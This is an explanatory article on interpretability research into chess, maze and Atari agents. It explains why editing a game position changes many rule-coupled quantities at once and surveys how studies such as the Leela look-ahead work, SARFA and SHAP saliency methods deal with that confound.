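# Isolating one concept when a single change to a game position alters many quantities at once

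## What changes when one piece is moved or one wall is added?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. Much of it focuses on networks that play board games or solve mazes, where the rules are exact and a strong program can supply the best move for comparison. People also have established terms for these games, such as threats, open lines and safe kings in chess, so a researcher can ask whether a network responds to the same things.

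One way to find out what a network responds to is to make an *edit*, a deliberate change to the position such as moving a piece or adding a wall, and compare the network's output before and after. But under the rules of the game, a single edit changes several things at once. A piece on a new square attacks different squares, blocks different lines and has different moves available, and the network may have responded to any of these differences.

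### What a game-playing network takes in and puts out

DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi by having it play against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe its chess network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The input is a stack of 8×8 grids of numbers. Twelve of the grids give the placement of the pieces, one grid for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. Further grids hold the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and move counters. From this the network computes two outputs:

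(**p**, v) = f(**z**⁰)

Here **z**⁰ is the input. The *policy* **p** gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value* v is the expected result of the game. The network has 20 layers between input and output, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into 16,384 new ones, called *activations*. During play, a search procedure calls the network many times to try out lines of moves, but interpretability studies usually examine the network without the search.

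Other chess networks differ in detail. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine modeled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's score from the final states of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The Maia networks predict the moves of human players. Maia-2 and Maia-3 also take the players' ratings as input. Maia-3 gives a raw score, or *logit*, to each of 4,352 conceivable moves, according to Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

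None of these inputs contains a count of attacks or a list of threats. A network that uses such things must compute them from the placement of the pieces, and researchers have a few standard tools for checking whether it does. A *probe* is a small separate model, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the position from the network's activations. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations carry information about that property. *Ablation* removes the contribution of one component and measures how the output changes. Litman, for instance, subtracts the output of one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, and records the change in a move's logit. *Activation patching* needs two inputs, typically a position and a slightly altered copy. The researcher runs the network on both, then reruns it on the original while overwriting one part of its internal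 state with the matching part from the altered copy's run. If the output changes, that part held information that differs between the two positions and affects the output.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 172 yes/no chess concepts on Maia-2 and varied only the player rating given to the network. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating, but the quality of play changed a great deal. On positions selected because a low rating makes the network blunder, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest rating band and 89.4% in the highest band reported. So a probe can succeed whether or not the information it reads affects the chosen move.

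Ablation and patching come closer to showing what information a network uses. Jenner and colleagues patched Leela one square and one layer at a time on hard puzzles. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's *second* move of the winning line would land cut the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the less obviously relevant squares averaged 0.55. But the patched activations come from a copy of the board with a piece added, removed or moved, so anything unclear about that edit carries over to the result.

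### Base facts and derived quantities

A *base fact* is something the experimenter can set directly, such as which piece stands on which square, which side is to move, or whether a wall separates two cells in a maze. A *derived quantity* is a number or a yes/no property that follows from the base facts and the rules, such as how many moves a rook has or the length of the shortest route to the exit.

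McGrath and colleagues formally define a concept as any function c: ℝᵈ → ℝ that a person specifies in advance on the network's input, where d is the number of values in the input. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A concept has the same value in a given position whichever network is under study, and whether or not that network represents it. Because the value depends only on the position, nobody can change that value directly. To raise mobility, for example, one has to move pieces until the function returns a larger number.

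For most of their concepts the team did not have to write the functions. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, used to score positions by adding up hand-written terms, and McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from version 8. The main ones are these:

| Term | What the score depends on |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, each with a set value that varies with the phase of the game |
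| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| Threats | Undefended pieces under attack, pawns that can safely advance to attack something larger, and similar features |
| King safety | The number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king, the pawn shelter in front of it, and other features |

The remaining terms cover pawn structure, passed pawns, space, each type of piece and the total score. The team added 116 concepts, including forks, pins, whether the side to move is in check, and whether it can capture the queen. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, but its terms are still used. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) notes that the engine's developers later switched to a small neural network and removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in 2023, so there is no newer human-readable version.

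Mobility, threats and king safety all depend on which squares the pieces attack, so a single new attack can change all three scores at once, regardless of what any network has learned.

### A rook moves one square

A small chess position shows how many quantities a single change can alter. Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column, or file, and a number for its row. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on d5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. The rook attacks the bishop along the d-file and no black piece defends it, so White can take it without losing the rook. Players call such a piece *hanging*.

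The edit lifts the rook from d1 and puts it down on e1. Everything else stays as it was, including White's turn, which is why this is an edit and not a move in the game. In AlphaZero's grids for the current board, exactly two entries change: one goes from 1 to 0 and its neighbour from 0 to 1. (AlphaZero's usual input also includes the seven preceding positions, so an experimenter has to decide what to do about those.)

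| Derived quantity | Rook on d1 | Rook on e1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rook attacks the undefended bishop | yes | no |
| Rook's mobility (squares it can move to, captures included) | 9 | 12 |
| White can give checkmate in one move | no | yes |
| White can give check | no | yes |
| White's legal moves in total | 17 | 20 |
| Material, White minus Black (pawn 1, bishop 3, rook 5) | +2 | +2 |
| Rook stands on a file with no pawns | yes | yes |

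From d1 the rook can move to nine squares: a1, b1, c1, e1 and f1 along its row, and d2, d3, d4 and d5 up the file, capturing the bishop on d5. From e1 it can move to twelve, five along the row and seven up the file, because nothing blocks the file.

That clear file also makes the checkmate possible. A rook on e8 attacks the black king along the back row, the king's own pawns occupy the three squares in front of it, and the bishop can neither capture the rook nor block the check. A rook on d1 can't deliver the same mate on d8 because the bishop is in the way. Moving the rook one square sideways therefore ends its attack on the bishop and gives it a clear path to the back row at the same time.

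Suppose a researcher believes that a network favours White in the first position because it registers the hanging bishop. The edit removes the attack, so the researcher expects the value to fall. A rise would not refute the hypothesis, because the edit also gave White a forced win. A change in the policy is no easier to interpret, because the edit made capturing the bishop illegal and added a legal move that ends the game. Material and open files, the two unchanged rows, cannot explain a difference in output. Moving the rook to some other squares would change a different set of rows, which could help isolate the concept.

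Sandmann and colleagues measured how every legal move, typically 30 to 40 per position, changes the 93 Stockfish concepts in 10,000 positions. For a position s, a legal move m and the resulting position s′, they computed the change Δc = c(s′) − c(s) for each concept, taking the mover's point of view both times. A real move passes the turn and an edit need not, but as in the table, relocating one piece changes many quantities at once.

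Such coupling also makes their experiment harder to interpret. They adjusted Leela's activations to strengthen or weaken its preference for one concept at a time, then counted the puzzles it solved. They worried that a concept such as king safety might merely mark a type of move, so they measured how well the change in each concept identifies captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves among the likely candidates. The change in material identifies captures almost perfectly. Steering with concepts that marked a move type more strongly also tended to recover more of the puzzles that Leela had solved in its middle layers but then got wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Three of the four safety-related concepts recovered clearly more puzzles than this relation predicts, which is decent evidence that move type is not the whole explanation, though it may well be part of it.

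### A wall goes up beside the start

Adding one wall to a maze also changes many quantities at once, even though mazes have fewer rules than chess. In an open 3×3 grid, an agent starts at the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-right corner by stepping between cells that share a side. Every shortest route takes two steps right and two steps down in some order, so there are 6 such routes, each 4 steps long.

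Adding one wall between the start and the cell to its right leaves the shortest route at 4 steps, since the agent can begin by going down. But only 3 of the 6 shortest routes remain, and the start has 1 exit instead of 2. The distance from the start to the cell behind the wall increases from 1 step to 3, because the agent has to go down, right and up to reach it. The distance to the top-right corner increases from 2 steps to 4.

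This wall doesn't change the length of the route to the goal, so that length can't explain a change in the agent's behaviour. The cause could still be the number of exits, the number of good routes or the distance to nearby cells. It could also be that the agent used to step right and now can't.

Many studies use mazes without loops, where adding a single wall never leaves a valid maze. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers on such mazes because each has exactly one solution. A loop-free maze that joins n cells has exactly n − 1 connections (8 for a 3×3 grid). Each connection is the only link between two parts of the maze, so closing one with a wall cuts the maze in two. The experimenter must then open a different connection between the two parts, which means the smallest valid edit closes one connection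 and opens another. The solution has to change if the closed connection was on the path from start to goal, but if it was on a side branch, the solution stays the same and the branch attaches somewhere else.

Spies and colleagues ran into side effects of this sort when they looked for the internal features that represent individual connections in a maze. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They first compared the features in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because features involved in representing the path also changed. They instead trained decision trees, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the features whether a connection was present.

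The input format caused a further difficulty. These transformers read a maze as a text that lists its connections, so adding a connection makes the text longer. One of the two models failed on mazes with more connections than its training mazes had, so every attempt to make it ignore an added connection also failed.

The rules of chess also restrict edits. Litman wanted to compare a knight move that attacks both king and queen with the same move when it attacks only the queen. Removing the king is illegal, so Litman moved it to the nearest safe square and required the rest of the attack to remain. An experimenter can set base facts one by one, but not in every combination, and changing the board to make it legal again has other effects too.

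### The problem

McGrath and colleagues met this obstacle in their own work. They could not tell from their probes whether AlphaZero's network represented a given concept or something that merely accompanies it. The usual remedy is to intervene, but "many concepts are still entangled with one another". Their example is a queen pinned to its own king, where the queen blocks an enemy piece from giving check. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king, so the move changes both whether the opponent can capture the queen and whether the king is in check. One could remove the attacking piece instead, but that changes the material.

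In general, a researcher hypothesizes that an agent responds to one derived quantity, the *target concept*. The researcher can change it only by changing base facts, which also determine every other derived quantity under the rules. A *rule-coupled confound* is another derived quantity that changes with the target concept because of the rules and could explain the agent's response. If the target concept in the rook position is the attack on the bishop, then the rook's mobility and the mate on e8 are rule-coupled confounds, but material is not, because the edit doesn't change it. Repeating the edit with more networks or training runs does not remove the confounds, because under the rules the edit has the same side effects every time.

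## Why can a single edit not show what the agent responded to?

When an edit to a position changes both the target concept and the network's output, this shows that the network responds to the concept only if the edit changed nothing else that could have affected the output. Researchers often draw this conclusion but tend to leave that premise unstated. Without it, the conclusion can be false even though the concept and the output both changed.

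That premise is false in the rook position, because the edit that ended the attack on the bishop also gave White a mate in one. A network that responded only to available checkmates would also change its output, so a changed output is not evidence that the network being tested responds to the hanging bishop.

Suppose the network's value is a simple weighted sum, in which an attack on a hanging piece adds a and an available mate adds b. The edit then changes the value by

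Δv = b − a

If the value rises by 0.3, the network may ignore the attack (a = 0, b = 0.3) or give it a lot of weight (a = 0.5, b = 0.8). If the value doesn't change, the network may still respond to both quantities, with effects that cancel (a = b = 0.4), so an unchanged value does not refute the hypothesis. Real networks rarely combine quantities this simply, so even more explanations are possible.

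### More positions, same side effects

Repeating the edit on thousands of positions helps with accidental side effects. For example, moving a rook sideways sometimes gives it a clear path to the back row and sometimes takes one away, and over many positions such effects may roughly cancel.

Other side effects come with the edit every time. Suppose it is White's turn, White is not in check and the rook is not pinned. Then White can legally capture any black piece that the rook attacks, so moving the rook off the line always removes both the attack and the legal capture. If the attack adds a to the value and the legal capture adds c, the average change approaches −(a + c) as more positions are tested. A hundred times as many positions would make the error bar on that sum ten times narrower, but no amount of data can separate a from c.

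A correlation that just happens to hold in a dataset is easier to deal with. In recorded games, a white bishop on g2 often stands behind a pawn on g3, because players push that pawn to make room for the bishop. A probe trained on those games may fail to distinguish the two facts. But no rule connects them, so a researcher can look for games where the pawn went to g4, or set up such a position by hand. Separating the attack from the legal capture takes a different kind of edit, such as pinning the rook or giving Black the move, and either edit also changes other things.

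Choosing at random which positions to edit does not solve the problem either. It prevents systematic differences between the edited and unedited groups before the edit, but the edit itself still changes other quantities along with the intended one. Similarly, a trial of a pill with two active ingredients can show that the pill works but not which ingredient is responsible, however large the trial is.

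### When one edit is enough

One edit is enough when the claim concerns only the base fact, as in "In this position, the network's value is higher with the rook on e1 than on d1." The network always gives the same output for the same input, and nothing else in the input differs, so one comparison shows whether the claim is true for that position.

A single edit can also rule out any derived quantity that it left unchanged, such as material in the rook position, but it can't show which of the changed quantities was responsible. There is no one standard way to test the effect of increasing mobility, because many different edits would increase it, with different consequences. Causal models can state this ambiguity formally.

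### Three experiments on Atari agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) gave an early account of this problem for game-playing agents. It examined *saliency maps*, heat maps of the screen regions that most affect an agent's output, for agents that learned Atari games from the screen image. One common way to make such a map is to blur or mask each region in turn and measure how the output changes. A map made this way summarizes the effects of many small edits to the image. These edits don't change the game itself, and no state of the game would produce a screen with a blurred patch.

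They sorted manipulations into three classes:

| Class | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | Adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | Moving the agent to a new place |

In the causal modeling literature, a *fat-hand intervention* is a manipulation that is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things. Whether a manipulation preserves the relevant concepts depends on which concepts the researcher has listed. For example, a reflection preserves "there is a gap in the bricks" but not "the gap is on the left". The inference from a single edit would need an edit that changes one concept and nothing else relevant, and the table has no row for such an edit.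 For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues recommended semantics-preserving edits, which keep the concept and change other things, to check whether the response stays the same.

They also surveyed 90 papers to see how researchers had been using saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps, all in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Annasamy and Sycara tested two of those three by editing the game. They suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was repeating memorised routes, so they added a pellet next to a route from training, and the agent went past without collecting it. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. The pellet result is easier to interpret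 than most because the agent's actions did not change, so there is no change that a side effect of the edit could have caused. It still doesn't prove memorisation, since an agent could miss a pellet for other reasons.

For their own experiments, the team trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar. The agents were convolutional networks with a standard 2010s design, and the team called the choice of model arbitrary because they were studying the method. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly.

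In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps then highlight the tunnel, so people had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Researchers tested this by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways, expecting the high saliency to follow the tunnel if the conclusion was right. The tunnel's saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right.

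That edit also changed the distance from the tunnel to the paddle, which was on the right. So the team also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in another test they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. A true mirror image would also reverse the ball's direction of travel, which the team do not mention doing. The saliency pattern still did not carry over in either test. This is good evidence that saliency depends on location on the screen, as well as on the tunnel and its position relative to the ball and paddle. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the team measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aims only at tunnels on one side of the screen would fit the results.

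Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the agent has to traverse a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the agent's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The team tried four manipulations of the score:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- replacing it, at similar intervals, with a random number from 1 to 200
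- fixing it for the whole game at a value from 0 to 200
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

The team averaged 50 samples of 1,000 steps each. Reward over time differed from normal under all four manipulations, typically because the agent died early, but only the resets and random numbers clearly degraded play. The saliency of the score stayed close to normal throughout. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The team describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but by their own p-values only the one for the fixed score (p = 0.20) is insignificant. All the correlations are weak, and they are partly a result of how the team handled early deaths, after which they carried the last reward forward and set the saliency to zero.

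The lower rewards show that the agent's play depended on the displayed score. The edits are enough to support this claim because it is about a base fact. But the lower rewards don't show that the agent used the score to find its way, because unfamiliar input alone can make an agent play worse. The score doesn't count down or jump at random in normal play, so the edits also gave the network sequences of screens unlike those it had trained on.

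The third experiment concerned Amidar's enemies, which looked more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames the team compared the distance of each of five enemies with its saliency, and then they moved salient enemies closer and farther away. These are the correlations for the object-masking maps:

| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
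| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

None of the correlations in the last column is significant. In ordinary play, the fourth enemy's saliency rose as it came closer, with a tiny p-value, but the relation almost disappeared when the experimenters set the distance themselves. Maps made by blurring showed a similar pattern, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies in ordinary play and only one significant correlation, of −0.13, when the experimenters set the distance. Something else that accompanies closeness in ordinary play probably produced most of the original pattern.

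But moving an enemy changes more than its distance from the player. It also changes which passages the enemy blocks and how far it must travel along the passages to reach the player. The team's measure (horizontal plus vertical distance) ignores both, and either change could hide an effect of distance. The team also again measured saliency, not whether the agent avoided the enemy.

### Taking a piece off the chessboard

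In chess, the usual way to make a saliency map is to remove one piece at a time and see how the engine's evaluation changes. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object that removing or adding one piece is "likely to drastically alter the nature of any given position", and that even moving a piece often does the same.

Puri, Verma and colleagues had already tried to repair the method in *Explain Your Move* (2019). In their main example, White plays a bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen on d1 has no part in the tactic, but existing methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's position so much worse that the value of every move falls. Some also marked a black pawn on c6, because removing it made a different bishop move more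 attractive.

Their method, SARFA, applies two corrections. Let Q(s, a) be the engine's value for move a in position s, â the move it chose, and s′ the position without the piece. The first correction, *specificity*, compares the chosen move with its alternatives:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The sum covers only moves that are legal in both positions. If a removal lowers every Q by the same amount, P stays the same and Δp is zero. The second correction, *relevance*, reduces the score when the removal reshuffles the other moves. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the relative values of the other moves before and after the removal. The saliency S is then the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

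K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Some made-up numbers show the effect. Take a position with three moves, worth 2, 1 and 0, in which the engine chooses the first.

| Removed piece | Values afterwards | Fall in the chosen move's value | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that matters equally to every move | −7, −8, −9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One that the chosen move relies on | −1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
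| One that was holding back another move | 2, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A simple difference in the chosen move's value would rank the first piece highest, but SARFA scores it zero. The relevance correction is only partial for the third piece, which scores 0.51, down from 0.71 without the correction, even though removing the piece did not change the chosen move's value.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two older methods. They also checked the maps against pieces that strong players had marked as important in 100 puzzles, and SARFA did better than the older methods. So the maps seem to point people to the right pieces, but agreement with human experts can't establish what the engine responds to. The team also acknowledges that the method removes pieces one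 at a time and ignores dependencies between them, can't show that an empty square matters, and can produce invalid positions unless the experimenter rules them out. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021), by Fritz and Fürnkranz, proposes further changes to such maps.

The more recent *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) removes many combinations of pieces instead of one piece at a time. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If you start with only the two kings and add the other pieces one by one in random order, each addition changes the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning. A piece's score is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. The scores of all the pieces, added to the 50% for bare kings, give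 the engine's estimate for the full position.

Averaging does not remove the side effects, because each comparison still adds a whole piece, along with everything it attacks, guards and blocks. Some comparisons change even more, because Spinnato gives the move to the other side when a reduced board is illegal. If the board is still illegal, he scores it as a draw. He also warns that a piece's score is not the change that would follow from removing it from the actual position. He puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces besides the kings, because more pieces create too many combinations to evaluate.

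### Credit to a piece is not credit to a concept

Even a method that measured the importance of each piece perfectly would not identify which concept the agent responded to, because a single piece can contribute to several concepts at once. In the example from Puri and colleagues, the knight on a4 protects the bishop on b6 and blocks the black rook on a5 from moving down the file. Removing the knight leaves the bishop unprotected, unblocks the rook, and takes away a knight's worth of material, so a high score for the knight could reflect any of these changes.

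Checkmate is a cleaner case because the rules determine exactly which pieces are necessary. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, call a piece essential if the position is no longer checkmate without it. In one of their positions, a black queen on h5 checks the white king on h3. A black pawn on f4 guards the escape square g3, and White's own pawn on g2 occupies a square the king could otherwise move to. Removing any of the three ends the mate, so all three count as essential, although the queen gives check, the f4 pawn guards a square and the g2 pawn blocks one.

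Mücke and Pfahler trained a network that distinguished checkmate, check and neither with 99% accuracy, then applied several standard attribution methods to it. In this position, four of the methods clearly highlighted the king and queen but gave the two pawns low scores. The network may have relied on a shortcut, such as a queen near the king, or the methods may have missed its use of the pawns. We can't work out which pieces the network used from the rules that make the position checkmate.

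Shapley scores can also be identical for quite different reasons. Take two white pieces that together add 1 to White's advantage. In one case, each adds ½ whether or not the other is there. In another, neither adds anything alone, but together they threaten mate and add 1. The scores in the second case are

½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

for each piece, because each arrives first in half of the orders and adds nothing, and arrives second in the other half and adds everything. In the first case they are also ½ each. So the scores can't tell an engine that counts material from one that registers the joint threat. Removing one piece from the full board would separate these two cases, with a loss of ½ in the first and 1 in the second, but it would not show what the pieces achieve together.

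Hammersborg and Strümke trained a copy of a chess network together with a second network that hides parts of the board and is penalized for every part it leaves visible. They argue that the copy can't use what it never receives. This is a stronger guarantee than a saliency map offers, but it applies to the copy and not to the original network. The second network also sees the whole board, so its choice of what to hide can itself carry information. Even without that leak, the result would be a set of visible pieces and squares. The copy could compute mobility, threats or king safety from them, and the result would not show which it used.

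One of Spinnato's examples comes close to a claim about a concept, mobility. In a position with a rook on each side, the white rook scores 0.56 and the black rook 0.32, and he attributes the difference to the pawns that restrict the black rook's movement. That is plausible, but the rooks also differ in what they attack and defend, and the method never varied mobility while leaving a rook in place. A direct test would keep the black rook where it is and move one of the pawns that restrict it. Moving the pawn would also change the pawn structure and the squares it guards, so researchers now often use a computer to search for edits that change little else.

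## How do researchers find an edit that disturbs little else?

An experiment on thousands of chess positions needs thousands of edits, too many to design by hand. Jenner and colleagues wrote a program that proposes a few hundred small edits to each position, discards most of them and keeps the one that seems least disruptive. They wanted to know whether Leela's network uses *look-ahead*, meaning that later moves in a line affect which move it chooses now. To test this, they needed edits that spoil the best move because of what happens later in the line.

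### From a few hundred candidates to one edit

The positions are puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. The team count each player's turn as one move, so the third move of a line is the solver's second. In one example, White's knight moves to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

The search uses Leela, the network under study, which has 109 million adjustable parameters, and a weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000. The team kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and the weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained.

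For each puzzle the program generates every board that differs from the original by one of these changes:

- adding a pawn of either colour on an empty square
- removing a pawn
- moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square

It drops illegal boards, such as those where the side that has just moved is in check. The team left out pawn moves and added pieces to keep the search small, and report that they almost always found a good edit without them. Three filters then reduce the list:

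| Requirement | Cutoff | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Leela must turn against the old best move | Its probability falls below 10% | Edits that leave Leela's choice much as it was, so that patching would have nothing to reveal |
| The weak network must hardly react | Its log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2 | Obvious refutations, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the move lands |
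| The position must not become much better for the solver | Leela's win probability minus its loss probability rises by no more than 0.1 | Edits that make some other move very strong, such as an enemy queen on a square where the solver can capture it |

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Leela starts at 50% or more and must end below 10%, so its log odds fall by more than 2.2. The search allows the weak network's log odds to fall by at most 0.2, about one eleventh as much. A fall of 0.2 would take a probability of 10% to 8.3%.

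Among the edits that pass, the program keeps the one that least changes the weak network's probabilities over all moves. It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

M = ½(P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

P and Q are the weak network's move probabilities before and after the edit, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses. The divergence alone can miss a large relative drop in the best move's probability. If an edit cut that probability from 5% to 1% in the weak network and the other moves kept their proportions, the divergence would be only 0.007, out of a maximum of 0.69. The log odds would fall by 1.65, so the separate filter would catch the change.

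### A weak network instead of a list

Nobody has a complete list of the derived quantities that could confound an edit. But even a weak network has to respond to some of them to play at all, presumably the simpler ones, such as material and direct attacks. If an edit changes one of these in a way that affects the choice of move, the weak network's output should change too, and the search will reject the edit. The remaining edits should affect Leela through something the weak network doesn't compute. Researchers don't have to name the quantities, so the method could also work in games without established evaluation terms, if a suitable weak network exists.

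The filters check only the weak network's output, so they can miss side effects that cancel, as they could in the weighted sum for the rook position. An edit might increase mobility and expose the king, leave the weak network's probabilities almost unchanged, and still affect Leela, which may weigh the two differently. Choosing the smallest change among hundreds of candidates probably makes such cases more common, because an edit whose side effects cancel can score as well as an edit with none. The filters also miss changes in any quantity that is too complicated for the weak network's 390,000 parameters to capture, whether or not it relates to future moves.

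The method also restricts which concepts a researcher can study. If the target concept is the attack on a hanging bishop, even a weak network probably responds to it, so the filters would tend to discard the edits that remove the attack. The search is better suited to hypotheses about something only the strong network can do than to hypotheses about mobility or material, for which it is a poor fit.

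The search also doesn't check whether the old best move has actually become bad. It requires Leela's probability for that move to fall, but this can happen because Leela misjudges the edited board. A conventional engine could check the move. Because the search keeps only edits that change Leela's output a lot, the existence of a large effect is not a finding, and only the effect's path through the network is informative.

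The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the unfiltered puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, typically because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects when the two squares differ, so their average effects would probably be smaller on a more ordinary sample. They chose the cutoffs by looking at a few examples and call them "somewhat arbitrary". But they did not tune them on the results of their interpretability experiments, which matters because a search like this could produce almost any pattern with enough tuning.

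### What the edits contribute to the look-ahead claim

With these edits, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, as described earlier, compared with 0.55 for other squares. The comparison is strict because the 0.55 is an average of the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the edited square and the targets of the first and third moves. The important square also changes with depth, from the edited square in early layers to the third move's target in the middle layers and the first move's target near the end.

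All of these measurements use the same edited boards, so the severity of the edits can't explain why one square matters more than three times as much as the most influential of 61 others. The comparison is good evidence that Leela's choice of first move depends on information stored at the third move's target square.

It is less clear what that information is. In the rook example, the edit altered h6, which is on the file where the rook gives mate. Whatever stands on h6 can affect which squares a rook on h4 would attack, which is a fact about the current board. The patched activations could therefore represent "a rook on h4 would have a clear path" instead of "the rook will go to h4 and give mate". The search also favours edits of this kind because it rejects those that directly refute the first move. The remaining edits have to make the line fail later, which in a short line often means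 at the third move. We would expect some concentration of effects around that move's target square in any network that uses facts about the square, however it uses them.

The look-ahead claim rests on ablation as well as on the edits. Patching drew the team's attention to one attention head, which they then tested by ablation on the original boards. The head has 4,096 weights that control how much each square draws on each other square. Setting the weight from the third move's target to the first move's target to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. On the puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, however, zeroing the other 4,095 had the larger effect.

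Some heads have attention that resembles the moves of one type of piece. In a further ablation, the team took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and stopped them from passing on information from that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer lines, while doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. The team also trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. A probe for that move's target square reached only 15% on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues add that the results hold for Leela's value output, which shares most of the network with the policy.

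These tests have their own limitations, but a badly chosen edit would not affect them. The edits were mainly useful for finding where to look and for comparing squares.

### Longer lines and two good moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same edit search to lines of five and seven moves and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each digit in a puzzle's label identifies a move's landing square, so in 112 the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in 123 all three squares differ. Patching the third move's target had the largest effect in the 112 puzzles, a smaller effect in 123 and the smallest in 122.

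The fifth move's target mattered a great deal in some groups (11223) and hardly at all in others (11233), which suggests that an average like 1.88 combines quite different cases. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz also had to relax the puzzle selection to get 2,200 seven-move puzzles, allowing the weak network up to 20% on the first move.

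Cruz then looked at positions where Leela gives substantial probability to two first moves, each with its own continuation. Cruz applied the filters to both lines because an edit that spoiled only one would leave a board that favoured the other, making the patching results hard to interpret. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and the main line could not end in checkmate, because Leela seemed to handle mates differently. Only 609 of Lichess's 4,062,423 puzzles met all the conditions, or about one in 6,700.

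In these puzzles, patching the target square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. The result is consistent with that, but move probabilities sum to one and these two moves share most of the total, so anything that makes one less likely will tend to make the other more likely, even if the network never compares them. The result does suggest that each line's later square matters to that line's first move. The groups Cruz plots are small, from 36 to 111 puzzles.

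Better edits can't settle every question about look-ahead. A network that had learned many multi-move patterns could apply them without working through a line step by step, and its first move would still depend on the later squares. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### An edited board has no past

Leela's standard input has 112 grids, 91 of which describe the seven preceding positions. A researcher who edits the current board must also fill those 91 grids.

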